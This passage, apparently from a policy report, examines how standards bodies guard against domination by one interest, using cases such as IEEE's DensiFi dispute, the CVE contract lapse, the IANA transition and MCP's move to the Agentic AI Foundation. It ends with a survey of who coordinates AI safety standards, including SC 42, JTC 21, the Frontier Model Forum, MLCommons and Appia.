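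ISO's guidance to its national members goes further and rules out quotas because technical fields differ too much for a general formula. This objection has some merit. In 2018 the forensic academy left one committee seat empty because nobody had applied in the consumer category. But if a standards body only has to give everyone a chance to take part, its committee can still be made up entirely of producers.

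US government policy falls between ANSI's percentages and the international principles. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) guides federal agencies in applying the 1995 act on market standards, and tells them to prefer standards from voluntary consensus bodies. Such a body must have meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating the decisions, though the circular gives no percentages. The body must also give people enough time to review drafts, let them see each other's objections, and offer an impartial appeal on procedure.

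These conditions would help the committee of 12 if the drafter sent out texts too late or concealed objections. But the circular governs agencies and gives participants no way to overturn a standard. An agency should consider, among other factors, how well the process met the conditions and whether fees kept small firms or public-interest groups away. It may also use a standard from a closed group of companies if no suitable consensus standard exists. The main penalty for a dominated process is therefore that the government, a large customer, may not use its standard.

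### The European Union's reserved decisions

European law limits who takes the formal decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) covers standards that the European Commission requests in support of EU law. Since 9 July 2023, only representatives of national standards bodies may make three kinds of decision about them:

- whether to accept or refuse the Commission's request
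- whether to accept the new projects needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

The Commission may send requests only to organisations that follow this rule. At CEN and CENELEC, which cover most fields outside telecommunications, the national members from the European Economic Area make the decisions, as CEN-CENELEC (2023) explained before the change took effect. Members from other countries can still take part in the work, but they can't block a standard's adoption.

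The lawmakers justified the change by saying that national bodies are best placed to take account of the EU's interests and values, and of the public interest. The change matters most at ETSI, where large companies have considerable voting weight. A company can no longer use that weight to adopt or refuse a standard that the Commission has requested.

A company can still write the draft, since the regulation doesn't reserve the technical work for national bodies. In the committee of 12, national bodies would vote on a text that the same expert had written. Companies can also try to influence the national bodies, as South Africa's standards body alleged they had done over Office Open XML. The regulation calls for a balanced representation of interests but, unlike ANSI's rules, sets no maximum share for any interest.

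These arrangements may soon change. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards, which would repeal the existing one. The Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, partly through binding deadlines. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the proposal would keep most of the existing structure but allow the Commission to send some requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

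The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* adds that these organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. The proposal would also strengthen the duty of European and national bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. It needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council.

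Shorter deadlines can make wider participation harder to achieve, since small organisations find it hardest to respond quickly. The consumer organisation ANEC supports the revision but warns, in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. If the new outside organisations don't have to meet the same conditions as the three established ones, an urgent request could go to a body that a few companies control.

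### Caps on employers and coalitions

Limits on interest categories do not stop one company from filling most of a category's seats. Some organisations therefore limit how many members can come from one employer. The IETF chooses most of its leaders through a nominating committee, whose ten voting members are picked at random from volunteers. At most two of the ten may have the same primary affiliation.

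The cap limits any one company to two seats. Without it, random selection would give less protection than it seems to. If one company's staff made up 30% of a large pool, the company would get three seats on average and have about a 15% chance of getting five or more.

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many computers, has a similar rule for its elected steering committee. No more than two of the seven seats may go to people from the same employer. If three people from one company finish among the top seven, the third loses the seat to someone with fewer votes. If a takeover or a change of job breaks the limit between elections, someone has to resign.

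Both caps are easy to run and add almost no delay. A company can evade them by relying on consultants, or on people at a supplier or partner firm whose affiliation looks independent. The caps also apply only to the people who choose leaders or oversee the project, so an employer with two seats, or none, may still do most of the technical work.

A cap on each employer also fails when several employers act together. In June 2016 the engineer Graham Smith complained about the group writing the Wi-Fi standard 802.11ax at the IEEE, an engineers' association. An investigation found that members of a private alliance called DensiFi had dominated the group by coordinating their positions and keeping outsiders' proposals from fair consideration. The investigation identified 18 companies that had belonged to the alliance, including Apple, Huawei, Intel, Qualcomm and Samsung. A limit of one vote per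 company would still have left them with up to 18 votes.

The IEEE instead decided in November 2016 to count the votes of everyone affiliated with DensiFi's members as a single vote until the alliance followed good practice or ceased to be active. According to the *Appellants' Appeal Brief* that Smith (2017) filed alongside Ericsson and the technology company InterDigital, the working group's chair then invited the companies to declare that they had left the alliance. By 16 December they had all done so and recovered their votes, in time to vote on the first full draft in a ballot that closed on 8 January.

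Smith and the two companies wanted the IEEE to suspend the work, keep the single vote in place for at least six months, and repeat every vote taken since DensiFi became active. They pointed out that in 2006 the IEEE had halted the ballots on another wireless standard, 802.20, and reopened the choice of technology. They had their own technology to promote, so readers should treat their claim that the whole draft was corrupt with some caution. But they had a good point about timing, because a cap imposed after the main design choices have been made can't restore proposals that a coalition has already shut out.

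The IEEE Standards Association's *Decision of the SASB Appeal Officers* (2017) dismissed the appeal 15 days after the appellants filed it. The officers reasoned that the IEEE's rules required corrective action and that the IEEE had taken some, so a complaint that the action was ineffective raised no procedural issue. The appellants could still ask the standards board for stronger measures, such as withdrawing the project or allowing one vote per organisation. The draft went ahead even though the IEEE had found dominance. In the forensic case, by contrast, the standard lost its approval without ANSI ever deciding whether anyone had dominated.

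### Equal chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council protects groups of members from being outvoted. Its members belong to an economic, an environmental or a social chamber, and each chamber has a third of the voting weight however many members it has. Within each chamber, members from richer countries together hold half the weight, and members from poorer countries hold the other half. A motion needs a majority in every chamber to pass.

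If the economic chamber has 300 members and the social chamber has 50, each social member's vote carries six times the weight of an economic member's, leaving aside the split between richer and poorer countries. If another 100 timber companies join, the economic chamber's share of the vote stays at a third, so recruiting allies into a large chamber does not increase its voting weight against the other two.

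Requiring a majority in each chamber matters as much as weighting the chambers equally. If 90% of the economic chamber, 70% of the social chamber and 20% of the environmental chamber support a motion, its average support is 60%. It would pass if the chambers pooled their votes, but it fails because the environmental chamber rejects it.

The smallest chamber is the most vulnerable. If its 50 members oppose a motion by 30 votes to 20, a company could reverse the result by getting 11 friendly organisations admitted. The same split in the economic chamber would be 180 to 120, and reversing it would take 61 new members. Equal chambers therefore need careful checks on who joins each one and who funds them, much as ANSI's categories do.

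Chambers probably take more time than employer caps because each one has a veto. If a typical motion had a 70% chance of winning in each of three chambers and the results were independent, it would pass only 34% of the time. The true rate should be higher because the chambers influence each other and people negotiate before they vote, but the negotiations take time. The vetoes also protect existing rules, which gives an advantage to chambers that prefer the current standard over those that want to change it.

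## Neutral hosts, shared funding and replacing the coordinator

Rules on seats and votes limit what a coordinator can get approved, but they don't provide anyone else to do its work. Even a balanced committee can stall if its secretariat loses its funding. Other remedies change who does the work, who pays for it, or who can dismiss the coordinator.

### The day the CVE contract nearly lapsed

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a unique identifier, so that software makers, security companies and their customers know they are discussing the same flaw. Several hundred companies and other organisations, called numbering authorities, assign the identifiers, mostly for flaws in their own products. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has operated the programme's central systems since 1999.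 The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays for them.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would expire the next day, with no renewal in place. The Record reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and included an option to extend it to 16 March 2026. CISA used the option that evening. Without the extension, existing records would have stayed available on GitHub, but new ones could have stopped being added.

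A gap in the CVE programme would do more damage now, because researchers are using AI to find flaws faster. According to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), the programme published more than 67,000 records between January and 18 September 2026, or about 250 a day. At that rate, a one-week gap would leave roughly 1,800 flaws without a shared name.

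The scare came from an unrenewed contract, and it showed that the CVE program depended on MITRE without MITRE dominating it. MITRE did not have to suppress anyone's views to become what critics cited in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) call a single point of failure.

Others immediately began preparing alternatives. Hours before CISA announced the extension, some members of the CVE board said they would form a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to maintain the programme. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) quotes their long-standing concern about a global resource "being tied to a single government sponsor". The Stack reported that week that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre had launched a decentralised numbering system. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since launched its own system for identifying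 flaws, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE identifiers so that numbering could continue in an emergency.

These arrangements protect against different failures. VulnCheck's reserved identifiers could cover a short interruption but would eventually run out. The CVE Foundation was a possible new host for the whole programme. The two European systems could continue if the American one closed, but while all three run, the same flaw may have several names, the confusion CVE was set up to end.

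### Safer money, same operator

CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the board learned in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said that the programme used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now had protected funding. The foundation began to reconsider its plans, and Allor suggested that working with the existing programme made more sense than fighting it.

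The terms of the new contract are secret, even from the board. CSO Online reports that one board member asked for a copy at several meetings and that MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request went unanswered. The 24-member board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions about how the programme runs. The new contract makes CVE's funding more secure, but CVE's users still can't check how well MITRE must perform to keep it.

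Two members of Congress proposed a larger change in an amendment to the annual defence bill. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, traced the proposal to the previous year's contracting trouble. runZero (2026), a security company, published an analysis by its vice president Tod Beardsley, who sits on the CVE board and worked on vulnerabilities at CISA until 2025. The amendment would make CISA, now the CVE programme's sponsor, its legal operating authority. A new board of at most 15 members would govern the programme. Up to seven seats would be permanent, including one for CISA, and CISA's director would appoint the rest. Funds would remain available until spent, and foreign governments could contribute.

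On a full board of 15 with seven permanent seats, CISA would hold one seat and choose who fills eight others, nine in total. The programme would depend more than ever on one government, although the amendment offers some protection against political control, because the director would have to consider outside recommendations and could remove members only for specific causes such as neglect of duty.

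Beardsley sees advantages in this. He wants a board that can order the operator to improve its data and whose members change regularly. His own membership is open-ended and began in 2017. He also worries that other countries will build separate systems if CVE becomes an explicit part of the US government, although they already cooperate with explicitly American bodies such as NASA. According to CSO Online, some Europeans have reportedly discussed changing an EU law so that it refers to ENISA's identifiers instead.

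The amendment has made little progress. On 30 June 2026, the House of Representatives rejected the rules for debating the defence bill, before it reached any amendments. When the House took up the bill again, the CVE proposal was not among the more than 300 floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House had passed its bill by November but that the Senate had not begun debating its own. CISA is ambivalent about legislation. DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reported in August that officials had warned against rules that would make the programme harder to adapt.

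In September, CISA published its own plan to improve the CVE programme. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes an official's commitment that the agency will keep leading CVE "into the foreseeable future". The plan sets no deadlines. Its proposed measures of success include the number of conflicts of interest that the programme finds and resolves, and the diversity of its numbering authorities. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that CISA could already publish many of these figures but does not.

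CISA has also had budget cuts and staff losses. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's work on tracking software flaws, would leave. A protected budget line makes another sudden lapse less likely, but the same two organisations still pay for and run the programme.

### Moving the internet's root out of government hands

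The transfer of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) went further because its designers specified how to replace the operator. IANA's naming function maintains the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, had performed this function since 2000 under contract to the US Department of Commerce. The department approved every change to the list and could invite bids from other operators.

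In March 2014 the department announced that it wanted to give up this role, but would not hand it to another government or an intergovernmental organisation. Companies, governments, engineers and user groups spent two years designing a replacement. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused a request by four states to stop the transfer.

Simply ending the contract would have left ICANN supervising itself, since it also hosts the process that makes policy on domain names. The reformers therefore separated the operator from the policy process. ICANN set up a non-profit called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) and contracted it to do the naming work. Three of PTI's five directors come from the staff of ICANN or PTI, and ICANN's nominating committee proposes the other two.

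A committee made up mainly of representatives of top-level domain operators checks PTI's performance against agreed targets every month. A wider review takes place at least every five years. If serious problems persist, the councils for generic domains (such as .com) and country domains can call a special review.

A review team can recommend creating a working group on separation. The working group can propose inviting bids for the work, making PTI independent of ICANN, or leaving things as they are. Creating the group and acting on its proposals require large majorities in the two councils and the approval of ICANN's board. If the board refuses, five groups called the Empowered Community can make it reconsider. They represent internet address registries, generic domains, country domains, individual users and governments. As a last resort, they can remove the whole board if four of the five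 agree.

The transfer changed the daily work much less. The same staff processed the same kinds of request, and ICANN still paid for the work. The main operational difference was that changes to the root zone no longer needed the US government's approval.

### Whether anyone would dismiss the operator

The US government was ICANN's customer for the IANA work and could threaten to take the contract elsewhere. In March 2012 it cancelled a tender for the work because no bid, including ICANN's, met its requirements, which included stricter rules on conflicts of interest. ICANN improved its offer and won the contract in July.

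Nobody has moved the naming function since 2016. This could mean that the threat of moving it makes PTI perform well, that PTI would have performed well anyway, or that moving it is too difficult. PTI has generally met its monthly targets, so the community has had little reason to try moving it.

The threat of replacement is credible partly because the work is narrow and easy to measure, and because the transition plan called for detailed instructions on handing it to a successor. The IANA name and web address belong to the IETF Trust, a separate body that holds intellectual property for the internet's engineers, so a new operator could take over without persuading everyone to use a new name.

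The number of approvals required weakens the threat. ICANN also controls PTI and its budget, and no other organisation has staff with recent experience of the job. The councils would have to stay united through a long dispute with a board whose cooperation they needed for everything else. The IETF has a simpler arrangement for the lists of technical codes that IANA maintains for it. Either side can cancel with six months' notice. That threat is more believable because the IETF can carry it out without anyone else's consent.

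The cost of moving also determines how badly an operator can perform before it is worth replacing. If a move costs $10 million and the members expect to stay with the new operator for five years, they gain only if the present operator is worse by more than $2 million a year. If good records and a tested plan cut the cost to $2 million, that threshold falls to $400,000 a year. Preparing for a move can therefore benefit a committee even if it never moves.

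### A new owner for the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. MCP is a standard way for AI models to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Competitors adopted it and so came to depend on a standard that belonged to a rival.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a neutral host, the Agentic AI Foundation, which announced its launch the same day (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a large non-profit that looks after open-source software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, and OpenAI and Block each contributed a project of their own.

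| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal owner | Anthropic | A legal entity for MCP within the Linux Foundation's group, with the trademarks held by the Linux Foundation |
| Budget, membership and new projects | Anthropic decided what to spend on MCP | The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board |
| Anthropic's formal position | Owner | One of eight platinum (top-tier) members |
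| Technical decisions | MCP's maintainers | The same maintainers, under the same rules |

MCP Directory's *MCP Foundation 2026*, a third-party guide, describes the new legal arrangements. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* explains that the foundation's board decides on investments, budgets, members and new projects, while each project controls its own technical direction. It adds that little changes for MCP and the same maintainers remain in charge.

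This division of powers deals with some fears about Anthropic better than others. Anthropic can no longer sell the standard or stop competitors from using the MCP name. But under the project's 2025 rules, MCP's lead maintainers can overrule the other maintainers, and at the time of the transfer the lead maintainers came from Anthropic. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so no company has reserved seats, but there is also no fixed limit on how many seats one company's employees can hold. A competitor who suspected Anthropic's engineers of favouring designs that suited Claude would have had the same reason for concern after the transfer as before.

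There were good reasons to keep the maintainers, who knew the protocol best. Replacing them all at once would have been risky for the many companies that relied on it. A change of owner can also gradually change who does the work, because competitors may be more willing to assign engineers to a standard that no rival owns.

The membership figures cannot show whether this has happened. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 146 members in February, after 97 had joined at once, but a member may pay its fee without writing any of the standard. A better test would compare who employed the people who wrote and approved changes to MCP in the year before and the year after December 2025. The largest employer's share and the concentration index would show whether the drafting had spread. If Anthropic's staff wrote 60% of the changes in both years, MCP would still depend on Anthropic as much as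 it did before the transfer of ownership.

### When the host becomes dominant

A neutral host has no product competing under the standard, but it still has interests. It needs members and fees, and it may want to attract more projects or keep the ones it has. It also controls things that the standard's writers would find hard to replace.

The name may be the most important of these. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally" and that it holds the trademarks and governance itself. This protects MCP from Anthropic, but it gives the Linux Foundation power over the maintainers. If the maintainers fell out with the host, the licence would allow them to copy the text and continue elsewhere, but they would probably have to rename it.

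Developers have left a host before, even when they couldn't take the project's name with them. In 2010 many of the people who worked on OpenOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office, broke away from its owner, Oracle. Oracle kept the name, so they called their version LibreOffice. It succeeded because so many developers moved together. A standard would be harder to move, since its users also need their products to keep working with everyone else's.

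The three cases divide control in different ways.

| | CVE | IANA naming function | MCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the name | MITRE | IETF Trust | Linux Foundation |
| Who pays for the central organisation | CISA | ICANN, mostly from fees on domain names | The host's member companies |
| Who does the daily work | MITRE and the numbering authorities | PTI | Individual maintainers |
| Who can replace them | CISA, when the contract allows | ICANN's community, with the board's approval | The maintainers, under the project's rules |

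Of the three arrangements, only IANA's gives the name to an organisation that has no part in running or funding the work. The Linux Foundation holds the MCP name and also hosts the project, though it leaves the drafting to the maintainers. MITRE has registered the CVE name as a trademark, so a new CVE operator would need MITRE's permission to use it or would have to persuade users to adopt another name.

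An organisation that hosts several standards can also influence which of them succeeds. Agentic AI Foundation material now covers five projects, including A2A, a protocol that Google created for communication between AI agents. If two hosted projects started to overlap, the board could favour one through its decisions on budgets and events without changing either specification, so the maintainers' technical independence would give them little protection.

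The host's largest funders can gain influence too. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists eight platinum members at launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All are companies, and at least five develop AI models. In Linux Foundation funds of this kind, each top-tier member normally appoints its own director. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate someone for a shared seat. There were 18 gold members at launch and 18 more joined in February, so all 36 would bring in $7.2 million at the full price.

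David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs the board. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) presents the growth in membership as a success, and for funding it probably is. The fees also make it likely that almost every director represents a company that can afford them. The host can be neutral between Amazon and Anthropic and still give little weight to people who are affected by the results but build nothing and pay no fees.

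A project can limit a host's power by putting its trademark in a separate trust and agreeing on the terms for leaving before it joins. Those terms could let a large majority of maintainers take the name, records and any unspent money to another host after six months' notice. They are much easier to negotiate while several hosts are competing for the project than after a dispute has begun.

### Sharing the cost

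Pooled funding gives the coordinator one budget from many sources and prevents any contributor from attaching conditions to its share. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting standards for American companies, used to rely partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and the companies that had to follow its rules. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on listed companies, roughly in proportion to their market value, so a company that disliked a proposed standard could no longer threaten to stop giving.

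The board seemed to become better at resisting pressure. In 1994 it dropped a plan to make companies count employee stock options as an expense, after fierce opposition from business and Congress. In 2004 it adopted a rule requiring this, although the House of Representatives had voted to weaken it. Secure funding may have helped, but recent accounting scandals had also made the public less sympathetic to the companies. The fee did not change who drafted the standards, and companies could still lobby the board or Congress.

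Few standards bodies can make anyone pay, but they can cap each funder's share of the budget. A cap can also shrink the budget. Suppose one company pays $600,000 of a secretariat's $1 million income and other funders pay the remaining $400,000. A cap of 20% would limit the company to $100,000, a fifth of the new $500,000 total. The secretariat would lose half its budget unless the other funders paid more. With a cap of 50%, the company could still pay $400,000, and the budget would fall only to $800,000.

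A new body with few supporters might therefore start with a high cap and lower it each year. A reserve that covers a year of costs would give the secretariat time to find new money if a large funder left over a disagreement. CVE had no second funder and apparently no reserve that could have kept it going after the contract ended.

Caps on financial contributions don't cover staff whom companies lend for free. If a company pays an engineer $200,000 a year to edit a standard, that support may not appear in the secretariat's accounts. The standards body can count the estimated cost of such help towards the cap, or at least publish who employs each editor. It also needs to treat funders under common ownership as a single funder.

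Public-interest groups may be unable to take part even when the secretariat is well funded. The ISO task group on risk management described earlier met for about 57 hours. If each hour of meeting takes two hours of preparation, one participant needs 171 hours, more than four weeks of full-time work. A company may easily spare this time, but a small charity has to take it from its other work.

European Union grants let ETSI's four civil society members employ staff and send experts to some committees, but these groups have had little influence at ETSI. Funding helps a group prepare and attend, but to have influence it also needs the committee to take its objections seriously.

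A coordinator that chooses which groups to fund might prefer agreeable ones, and a group that relies on the coordinator for its income may hesitate to criticise it. An outside fund that awards grants for a fixed term would be safer. California's utilities regulator instead compensates groups after a case if they made a substantial contribution to the decision. This rewards useful work, but a poor group must first find the money to take part and then wait to see if the regulator approves payment.

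### Making a handover possible

Changing editors regularly ensures that more than one person knows how to produce the standard. For example, Allen Wirfs-Brock edited the 2015 edition of the technical standard for the JavaScript programming language, Brian Terlson edited the next three, and small teams have shared the job since 2019. New editions have continued to appear every year. Changing editors was relatively easy because whoever proposes a feature drafts the text for it, and the committee decides whether to accept it.

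Rotation did not make browser companies less important to JavaScript, since a feature is of little use until they build it into their browsers. Rotation can also fail for lack of volunteers, as in the ISO groups that could not replace their chairs. A committee might do better to appoint a deputy editor from a different employer, let the deputy edit one section, and then have the two editors swap roles at the next revision. Training and disagreements over style take some time, but the committee finds out whether the deputy can do the job while the first editor is still there to help.

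A successor also needs the records, including the reasons for past decisions and the comments the committee rejected. If these are public, anyone can prepare to take over without asking the incumbent. Some material must stay private, such as personal data or details of unfixed software flaws. The standards body can leave copies with a third party, with instructions to give them to the successor if the coordinator fails.

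ICANN has arrangements for replacing companies that run newer top-level domains if they fail. The companies must regularly deposit copies of their registration data with an independent agent and provide a financial guarantee for emergency operations. ICANN also keeps standby operators under contract. It first used the system in December 2017, when it moved .wed to the British registry Nominet after the original operator had failed. The move showed that the data, money and contracts worked together, although .wed was tiny and a large domain would be harder to move.

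A standards committee could copy most of this cheaply. Its handover plan would list every account, document and regular task, name at least one organisation willing to take over, and set aside money for the old and new coordinators to work side by side for a few months. The committee could test the plan once a year by asking the standby organisation to process a round of comments or publish a minor correction. The coordinator's contract should also require it to help a successor. Because the current CVE contract is secret, the people who rely on the programme cannot tell whether MITRE has this duty.

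## Who coordinates AI safety standards today

Several bodies share the work of setting AI safety standards. National standards bodies control two formal committees, one international and one European, while companies dominate the membership of three newer organisations. A British charity and a network of government institutes also bring the parties together but don't run standards committees.

### The international committee, SC 42

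ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in 2017. ANSI, the American member of ISO, runs and funds the secretariat. Experts from many countries write the drafts in working groups, mostly at their employers' expense, and ISO and IEC earn money by selling the finished standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) lists 39 participating countries and 26 observers in SC 42 as of August 2024. By then the committee had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more.

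Each participating country has one vote. If all 39 vote on a draft, 26 must approve it, so 14 can block it. Companies have no vote, but a multinational can send experts to the national bodies of every country where it has offices. Fort sees a risk of industry capture because most national bodies are generalists that know less about AI than the companies they consult.

SC 42 lists its members by country, so the list doesn't show how many experts work for AI companies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* confirms that OpenAI takes part, but a breakdown by type of employer would require the working groups' attendance lists.

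The work could continue without ANSI, because ISO and IEC could give the secretariat to another national body. ANSI is based in the country with the most powerful AI developers, but that isn't evidence that it treats objections unfairly.

SC 42's more obvious weakness is that it is slow. Fort notes that the committee waits for its members to propose projects and typically revises a standard only every five years, although it can start a revision earlier. Its first standards also dealt mainly with terminology and AI in general, much less with the risks of frontier models. Developers who want agreed safety tests within months therefore have a reason to look elsewhere.

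### The European committee, JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes standards that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Denmark's national body, Danish Standards, runs the secretariat. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe how a standard normally gets its legal force:

1. The European Commission sends a request that lists the legal provisions to cover and sets target dates.
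2. Working groups write a draft, with an annex that matches its clauses to the law.
3. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the annex.
4. National bodies comment on the draft at the enquiry stage and later hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After the last step, regulators start by assuming that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets those requirements.

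A country's voting power at CEN and CENELEC depends on its population. *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025) lists Germany's two members among those with the most voting power. Sales of standards help pay for the central organisation, as they do at ISO and IEC. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that standards supporting a law are usually in high demand, which gives these bodies a financial reason to keep charging for them.

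JTC 21 depends more on the European Commission, which has no vote, than on its secretariat, Danish Standards, which another national body could replace. Nobody could replace the Commission, because a standard gives a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cites it. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate.

The main complaint about JTC 21 is that the technology industry is writing the rules for its own products. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, makes this argument in *Bias baked in* (2025). Euronews (2025) reports that of the 143 members the campaigners identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each. Civil society groups made up 9%, or about 13 people, and academics 16%.

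These figures probably cover less than half of the committee. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that JTC 21 has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. If there were exactly 300, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere between 26% (if none of the other 157 worked for one) and 78% (if all did). The count is good evidence that the committee has many company experts and few from civil society groups, but not that companies have a majority.

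The campaigners asked the Commission for official figures and published the exchange. The European Commission (2025) replied that consumer, trade union and children's rights organisations were taking part, and that several EU officials were following the work much more closely than usual. Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent and inclusive.

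JTC 21 has also fallen well behind schedule. The Commission originally asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, and most of the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets into a school, were due to apply from August 2026. The standards weren't ready, which was a major reason for postponing the rules. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

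In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the drafting. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a standard after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual formal vote.

The first measure narrowed participation in the drafting, at least for a time. Large companies can send teams to JTC 21, while academics and charities often rely on one person, so a small group of the most active experts is likely to favour companies. But the drafts still had to go to public enquiry, where anyone could comment through a national body. Skipping the formal vote may matter more, because it removes the national bodies' chance to reject changes made after the enquiry. To find out whether either measure changed what the standards require, someone would have to compare the drafts before and after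 the small group edited them and check which objections it dropped.

### The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry association for frontier AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members pay for a small staff, and their representatives make up the board. The staff and the members' experts write papers on good practice, such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

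The Forum's papers are recommendations, and no outside group votes on them. They can still become common practice because the companies that write them also develop many of the most capable models. The Forum could replace its staff without much difficulty, but it would lose most of its influence if the leading developers left. The companies are therefore more likely to dominate than the coordinator they employ.

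The Forum also controls money that outside researchers depend on. In October 2023 its founders and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, to support independent research on frontier models. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, administered the fund until the Forum took over in 2025. The Forum, whose board represents AI developers, now manages grants to people who study those developers' products.

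This creates a conflict of interest even if every grant so far has gone to the best applicant. A useful check would be to compare the topics and findings of projects funded before and after the change, along with the applications the fund rejected. Returning control of the grants to an outside administrator would remove much of the conflict without reducing the budget.

MLCommons is an industry consortium with more than 100 members, including companies and universities. It gets much of its income from membership fees. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers run AI software. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades language models on their responses to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and suicide. Working groups of volunteers from member organisations design the tests, with help from the staff.

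MLCommons keeps its benchmark's official prompts secret because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. This makes the benchmark more reliable but harder to replace. If MLCommons closed, others could copy the published method and practice prompts, but they would need the secret prompts to produce comparable grades. MLCommons could solve this by leaving a copy of them with a trusted third party. Outsiders also can't fully check whether the secret prompts are fair to every developer, so they have to trust MLCommons on that point. This dependence on one organisation is not a sign that it favours anyone.

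### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 to write criteria for checking whether an AI system meets its obligations. Existing standards often say what a company should do, such as manage risks, without specifying what evidence an assessor should accept. Appia intends to supply the missing detail. The Linux Foundation (2026) named 13 initial members, all of them companies. The Appia Foundation describes their roles on its website:

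| Role | Founding members | Share of the 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provide models, platforms or computing | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 31% |
| Use AI in industry, energy, medicine, networks or payments | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens | 46% |
| Test, assess or certify AI | Naaia, Nemko | 15% |
| Insure AI | Armilla AI | 8% |

If these roles were interest categories, AI providers would fall just below ANSI's one-third limit for a safety standard, and companies that use AI would exceed it. Neither group has a majority. The table has no row for people affected by AI systems, so even an equal split among the four roles would leave them out.

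Appia has three classes of member: steering members at the top, general members who help shape the whole programme, and contributor members who work on particular topics. All of them can join the working groups that write the specifications. A steering committee will decide whether Appia should also develop or own certification schemes. Appia's website doesn't list how many votes each class has, so outsiders can't tell whether general and contributor members together could outvote the steering members.

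Appia also plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society. The name implies that the board will advise but not vote, and the timing may limit its influence further. Nemko Digital (2026), part of one of the founding companies, said at the launch that Appia planned to release detailed specifications in August. The board did not exist in June, so on that timetable its members would have had at most two months to influence the first versions. In its appeal to companies, Appia stresses that "early participation is the chance to influence the criteria".

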